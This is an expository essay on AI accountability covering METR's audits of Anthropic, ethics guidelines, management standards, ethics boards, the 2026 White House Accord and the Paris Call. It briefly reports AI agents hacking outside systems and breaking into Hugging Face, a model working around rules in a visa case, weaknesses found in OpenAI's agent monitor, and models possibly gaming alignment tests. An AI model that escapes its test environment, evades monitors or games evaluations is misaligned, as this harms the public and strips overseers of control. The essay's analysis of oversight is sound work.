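In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, bringing METR much closer to the evidence. The announcement followed a pledge on external evaluators that Anthropic and other companies had made in the White House Accord. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It argued that giving a few outsiders deep access is the best way to be accountable for decisions that rest on information it cannot safely publish.

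The first large product of this access was a study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

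Readers can't check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. This is a real safeguard because readers at least know where the gaps are. But other researchers cannot repeat the analysis, whereas anyone with the right photographs could repeat *Gender Shades*.

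The audit with more access was less open. The October review relied on one document and was published without redactions, while the November study drew on internal data and interviews and was published with much of its evidence redacted. There is no obvious way to avoid this trade-off while the most informative facts are also commercially valuable. A second auditor with the same access could help by checking the first auditor's work, but the public would still have to trust the auditors without seeing the evidence.

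Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and had declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

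METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day as the study of progress. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Nothing public shows whether METR's review affected the decision, though the timing suggests it may have.

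Follow-up remains the weakest step. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI had used until 21 July to monitor its own AI agents, and they found several. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this.

### False reassurance

Some critics think such audits do more harm than good because they make people trust systems that nobody has properly checked. For example, Gerchick and colleagues recall that news outlets in 2023 told readers New York's new law required companies to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". An employer could comply with a ratio of 0.6, so a job applicant who believed the news would have been better informed without the law.

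Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR is too small, that it is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure of connections close enough that an accountant might have to decline the job: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

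The comparison with banks does seem too generous, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also suggests that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That is harder to accept, because a company trying only to look supervised would be unlikely to want its reviewer to publish that the risk report was "far from adequate".

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a problem that independence would not solve. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and training may just have taught their models to do well on the usual alignment tests. In terms of the seven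 steps, the criteria are missing, so the auditor has to rely on personal judgement. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop.

Defenders of auditing can accept most of this. Their best evidence is the Gujarat experiment, in which some of the same auditors gave false reassurance under one set of rules and mostly told the truth under another. If the rules make that much difference, it makes sense to respond to a bad audit by changing who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see, and what happens after a failure. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends similar changes for AI, including clear definitions of which systems the law covers, procedures for handing over data, a public register of audits, and regulators who can inspect companies and impose serious penalties.

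*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how thorough an audit was. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much on trust. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper suggests the first level as a starting point for advanced AI in general and the second level as an early goal for the leading developers.

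Labels like these would be useful because "METR reviewed it" can currently mean a light reading of one document or eleven weeks inside the company. But they would describe only how thorough the audit was, and people could easily mistake a high level for a clean result. They also would not supply the criteria that Cotra says are missing.

They would also leave open what happens when a company fails. Publicity alone apparently got the makers of face-analysis software to fix the fault, but they could do so with an update and had customers who might otherwise go elsewhere. An auditor whom a company can dismiss may do nearly as well with errors the company is willing to correct, such as a miscounted survey answer. That auditor is in a much weaker position when the right advice is to stop training a model that competitors are also racing to build, and no regulator can yet order a halt the way one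 can close a factory.

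## Surveys and document studies: ethics principles, boards and management standards

For now, developers decide whether to stop training a model, under whatever rules they have adopted. Companies, governments and professional bodies have written hundreds of such rules since about 2016. Researchers have compared the documents and interviewed the staff who are supposed to apply them. These studies mostly record what people have promised and what they say about their own workplaces.

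### Where ethics guidelines agree

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 documents in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues examined 200 documents in *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) and found that the same broad themes were the most common.

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Corrêa and colleagues, 200 documents |
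|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 83% |
| Justice and fairness | 81% | 76% |
| Avoiding harm (Jobin) or reliability and safety (Corrêa) | 71% | 78% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 67% |
| Privacy | 56% | 69% |

The two samples overlap and both come mostly from North America and Europe, so the second study does not independently prove a worldwide consensus. Counting mentions also gives a passing reference the same weight as a detailed commitment.

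Much of the agreement among these documents is only in their wording. Jobin and colleagues found that "transparency" could mean publishing source code, describing the training data, or telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Few documents defined responsibility. The documents named different parties as responsible and differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. The tribunal in the Air Canada case found a similar argument remarkable.

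Two policies that make opposite decisions about the same people could both satisfy a guideline that requires only "fairness". Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups and knows exactly who would repay, 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. If it lent to exactly those people, every good borrower would get a loan, but group B's approval rate would be half of group A's. If it approved 45 people from each group instead, the rates would match, but it would turn away 15 good borrowers in group A and lend to 15 people in group B who would default.

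Principles can also conflict with each other. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) give the example of audit logs, which help with accountability but create a privacy risk. In their pilot training sessions, participants had trouble even deciding which principle a problem fell under.

### Why principles may not be enough

Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known case against relying on such documents in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, such as doing no harm and respecting patients' autonomy. He argued that these principles work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacks.

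- **Common aims.** Doctor and patient both want the patient to get better, and the doctor has a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. A developer works for a company whose interests may conflict with those of users.
- **Professional history.** Doctors have inherited a long record of codes and hard cases about what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields and share no such tradition.
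- **Proven methods.** Hospitals have consent procedures, ethics committees and clinical guidelines that turn principles into routine. AI developers have few equivalents that anyone has tested.
- **Enforcement.** A negligent doctor can be sued or lose her licence. A developer who ignores a code of ethics can normally carry on working.

Without these conditions, Mittelstadt thought, agreement on principles would mainly hide political and moral disagreement. His proposals included licensing the developers of high-risk systems and shifting more of the responsibility from individual professionals to organisations.

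The point about enforcement has some experimental support, since showing developers the ACM's code made no measurable difference to their decisions. Of these points, enforcement has also changed most since 2019, because the EU's AI Act and new US state laws let regulators fine companies. The difference in aims remains, and it probably matters most when a safety concern would delay a product.

Elizabeth Seger replied to this kind of criticism in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She accepted that principles are a poor starting point for design rules, but argued that their main value is in gradually changing a field's culture. This is plausible but hard to test, because a culture can change for many reasons at once.

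Another reply is that a field can acquire the conditions it lacks. American medical research had ethical codes long before 1972, when the press revealed that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades. Two years later, Congress passed a law that required much publicly funded research to go through review boards, which could refuse to let a study begin. The law also set up the commission that wrote the field's best-known principles. So a field can gain enforcement fairly quickly, but in this case it took a scandal and a statute, which supports Mittelstadt's claim that principles are not enough on their own.

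### The charge of ethics washing

Some critics think companies publish ethics statements to put off regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up to write its ethics guidelines. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he complained that industry had dominated the group and that the final text no longer contained "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His examples were lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens' behaviour.

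Europe did later regulate AI through the AI Act of 2024, which bans social scoring but leaves out military systems. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) find the group's seven ethical requirements reflected throughout the Act, even though the guidelines were never binding. The guidelines evidently did not prevent a law and may well have helped to shape it. It is impossible to say whether they delayed it, because we cannot observe what Europe would have done without them.

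The charge looks stronger in the United States, where the federal government's main response to the incidents of summer 2026 was a voluntary accord.

### One duty in three frameworks

Frameworks are meant to turn principles into duties that somebody can check. For the invented hospital whose AI tool left a penicillin allergy out of a patient's summary, one sensible requirement would be that every AI system has a named owner with a duty to check that it works and the power to switch it off.

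NIST's AI Risk Management Framework comes close to this, but it and its companion playbook are voluntary, and NIST is revising both. *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists desirable outcomes, including that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems, document who is responsible for managing risks, and have executives take responsibility for decisions about those risks. *Govern*, part of the playbook, is more specific. It suggests that an inventory may include names and contact details for each system. An organisation can also ask who is "ultimately responsible for the decisions of the AI", and whether the person who receives a concern has authority to "modify, limit, or stop" its use. Oddly, the question about stopping appears under advice on retiring old systems, although the hospital would have done well to ask it before switching the tool on.

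ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, and outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets them. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Top management must assign responsibilities and authorities for "relevant roles". One control is to define AI roles "according to the needs of the organization", but an organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. The hospital could probably appoint one head of AI risk and be certified without making it anyone's job to read the summaries.

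The standard is firmer about approval. Designated managers must accept whatever risks remain after treatment, so an investigator should at least be able to find out who approved them. Its guidance on reporting concerns is also quite good, and a nurse who had noticed missing allergies could have used the channels it describes. It recommends that these be anonymous or confidential, that people who report be protected from reprisals, and that qualified staff have the power to investigate and resolve reports.

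NIST has published a table matching its framework to a late draft of the ISO standard. The table pairs the framework's outcome on documented roles with the ISO provisions on the same subject. An organisation that follows one framework has therefore done much of the paperwork for the other, but it can follow both without giving anyone the power to switch off a particular system.

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), from the European expert group AI HLEG, is a checklist for developers and deployers. Its accountability questions include whether the organisation has considered setting up an ethics review board or something similar. An organisation that considered a board and decided against one could truthfully answer yes. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), critics objected that the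 list has no assessment criteria and leaves businesses to assess themselves.

Some questions in the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI also fit certain products badly. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) applied the list to a driver-assistance system and found that several questions about human oversight made no sense, because a driver deals with the whole car and not with each subsystem. For such a product, naming someone who answers for how the subsystems work together would be more useful. Such a person might have helped with Uber's test car in Tempe, on which Uber's software had switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

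Buscemi and colleagues translate the AI Act's duties into specific checks. For responsibility, an assessor confirms that a chart defines who does what at each stage of a system's life. They divide the checks into "controls", which examine procedures and documents, and "tests", which measure how a system behaves. All 12 checks for human oversight and accountability are controls, so an assessor could confirm that the hospital had a responsibility chart and an override button without finding out whether a clinician would notice a missing allergy.

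### Which mechanisms anyone has evaluated

Chaturvedi and colleagues rated how mature different accountability mechanisms are. Technical ones such as logging scored highest. Human oversight scored lower because researchers had mostly tested it in simulations. Few studies examined governance committees and similar structures for AI. The reviewers warn that a committee can exist and meet "without any recorded instance of it altering a deployment decision". The law is most specific about human oversight and monitoring after release, although the evidence for these is weakest.

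The reviewers also compared their own framework with fourteen others, including NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001. None of the fifteen was reported to have been validated in real use, so nobody can yet tell a hospital whether adopting one would reduce harm to patients, or by how much.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has agreed what to measure. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest recording how often reviewers override a system and how long they spend on each case. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous. If reviewers override 2% of summaries, the tool may be very good, or the reviewers may be approving almost everything unread. The hospital could find out by slipping in 100 summaries with known omissions and counting how many the reviewers caught. If they caught only 30, their sign-off would be a weak safeguard, even if the hospital's responsibility chart were complete.

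### What ethics staff report

Interviews can show why an ethics framework that seems sound does not change a product. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, draws on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. It describes company policies, daily practice and results as largely disconnected.

Work revolved around product launches, so an ethical concern tended to look like a threat to the schedule. Incentives were also an obstacle because companies set goals in numbers. An engineer can show that a change increased use by 2%, but her ethics colleague cannot easily show that her work prevented a harm. Ethics staff had to persuade people they could not instruct, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from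 marginalised backgrounds.

Other studies found similar obstacles. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) and found that companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people, mostly software engineers, and interviewed 21. Whether people felt able to act on a concern depended partly on whether they could afford to lose their job and whether they needed it for a visa. Prégent and Grinbaum cite a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris in which practitioners found it particularly hard to turn ethical requirements into design measures. This suggests better tools would help some practitioners, although junior engineers would still lack the authority to postpone a launch.

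The interviews include only people who agreed to talk, and those whose concerns always got a fair hearing may have had less reason to take part. Managers might also describe the same disputes differently. The interviews therefore cannot establish how often companies ignore good advice, but the obstacles match those that investigators found in records elsewhere. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a *New York Times* report from September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff had seen a danger but lacked the authority to make anyone act on it.

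### Ethics boards and their powers

A board can be more independent than an employee, but what it can do depends mainly on what the organisation needs from it.

Google announced an eight-member council of outside advisers on AI ethics in March 2019. Over 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, partly because of her views on transgender rights. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The council was designed only to give advice, so Google didn't need its approval to release products and could close it with little consequence beyond embarrassment.

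Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, took its ethics board more seriously at first. In 2019 the company accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on its body cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive publicly proposed stationing such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Although the board had no veto, its members had real power in being able to resign publicly, which they could do only once.

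Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review required researchers applying to a large AI grant programme to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A faculty panel then discussed the plan with them, and they received no money until they had completed the process. Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year in *Ethics and society review* (2021). All the researchers who responded were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project.

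The sample was small, and the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. The answers were also self-reported by people who may have wanted to please a panel they would meet again, and they do not show that the changed projects did less harm. Still, the review took place while the projects were easy to change, and researchers could not get funding without it. Commercial developers face no such condition unless an investor, customer or law imposes one.

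Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the most formal power of the four. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) that the trustees may not directly hold company stock and that the trust elects a majority of the company's board. On almost everything else, a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

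| Body | Power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Advice | Google closed it before its first meeting |
| Axon's board | Advice and public resignation | Axon took its advice in 2019 and paused the drones after members quit in 2022 |
| Stanford's review | No grant until the process is complete | 58% of respondents felt that it influenced their design |
| Anthropic's trust | Elects most of the directors | Can affect a release only through those directors |

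Choosing directors is a serious power because a board can dismiss a chief executive. But it is slow, and the trustees would have to learn of a problem first. It is better suited to correcting a company that has been careless for a year than to handling an alert that needs a response in 30 minutes.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up:

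1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to ensure that they do not get into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

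This is close to what NIST calls "lines of defense", where separate teams are responsible for development, risk management and auditing. It would have improved on the setup at Uber's self-driving division, which had no safety department. If the internal team can report directly to the board committee, the committee could also hear about problems that a manager would prefer to keep quiet.

The accord is entirely voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted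 several of the practices. Controls of the kind described in the first layer therefore existed before the summer's incidents and failed to prevent them.

None of these accounts mentions a deadline, a penalty or a power to stop a release. The internal team and auditor report what they find, and the board committee is supposed to ensure that the company deals with it, but the company could do so after launch. In practice, the power to stop a release stays with the chief executive and the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so committee members who blocked a product against his wishes could lose their seats.

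The layers may also be less independent than they look. Suppose each would miss 30% of serious problems. If their mistakes were unrelated, all four would miss the same problem less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.8%). But if the internal team, the auditor and the committee see only what the internal controls have flagged, they will miss everything those controls miss, and at least 30% of serious problems will get past all four. OpenAI ran its hacking tests in July without the monitors it used elsewhere, so an auditor who relied on alerts would have had little evidence to review. Auditors therefore need raw logs and the freedom to choose which ones to examine.

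The accord also does not define what counts as an effective control. Company representatives will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the companies under audit will help write the criteria. They know the technology best, but they have an interest in criteria they can already meet. Trump said he was considering a ten-person safety committee, which could perhaps take over some of this work if its members came from outside the industry.

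### Microsoft's draft code and the Paris Call

Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct the same month. THE Journal summarised it in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Unlike the accord, which covers how companies organise themselves, the code covers how models should behave. Under the code, human control ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

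That last requirement addresses what went wrong in the visa case. An evaluator can also test it, by repeatedly giving a model a task that it can complete only by breaking a rule and counting how often it breaks the rule. But a code like this does not require a manager to delay a model that fails the test. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

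The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

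| Document | Main promise | Deadline | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Four layers of controls and auditing | None reported | The company's own management and board |
| Microsoft's draft code | Models that stay under human control | Revision to guide development from 2027 | Microsoft's management and board |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | None | No new body |

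The promise to share alerts might be the most useful one in the Paris Call. Irregular's faulty test environment affected four developers, and a prompt warning would have helped other customers of testing firms. But the promise covers "serious" incidents, which leaves each company to decide which ones to share, and the disputes over the EU's reporting rules show how differently a company can treat two cases.

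Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights from theft, although a company may have good reasons not to publish its security measures.

OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83%. The following summer, its agents broke into Hugging Face. The researchers could score only what OpenAI had published about its safeguards, and could not check whether those safeguards would stop an agent from leaving its test. One incident does not make the score meaningless, and a company that publishes a lot is easier to hold to its commitments.
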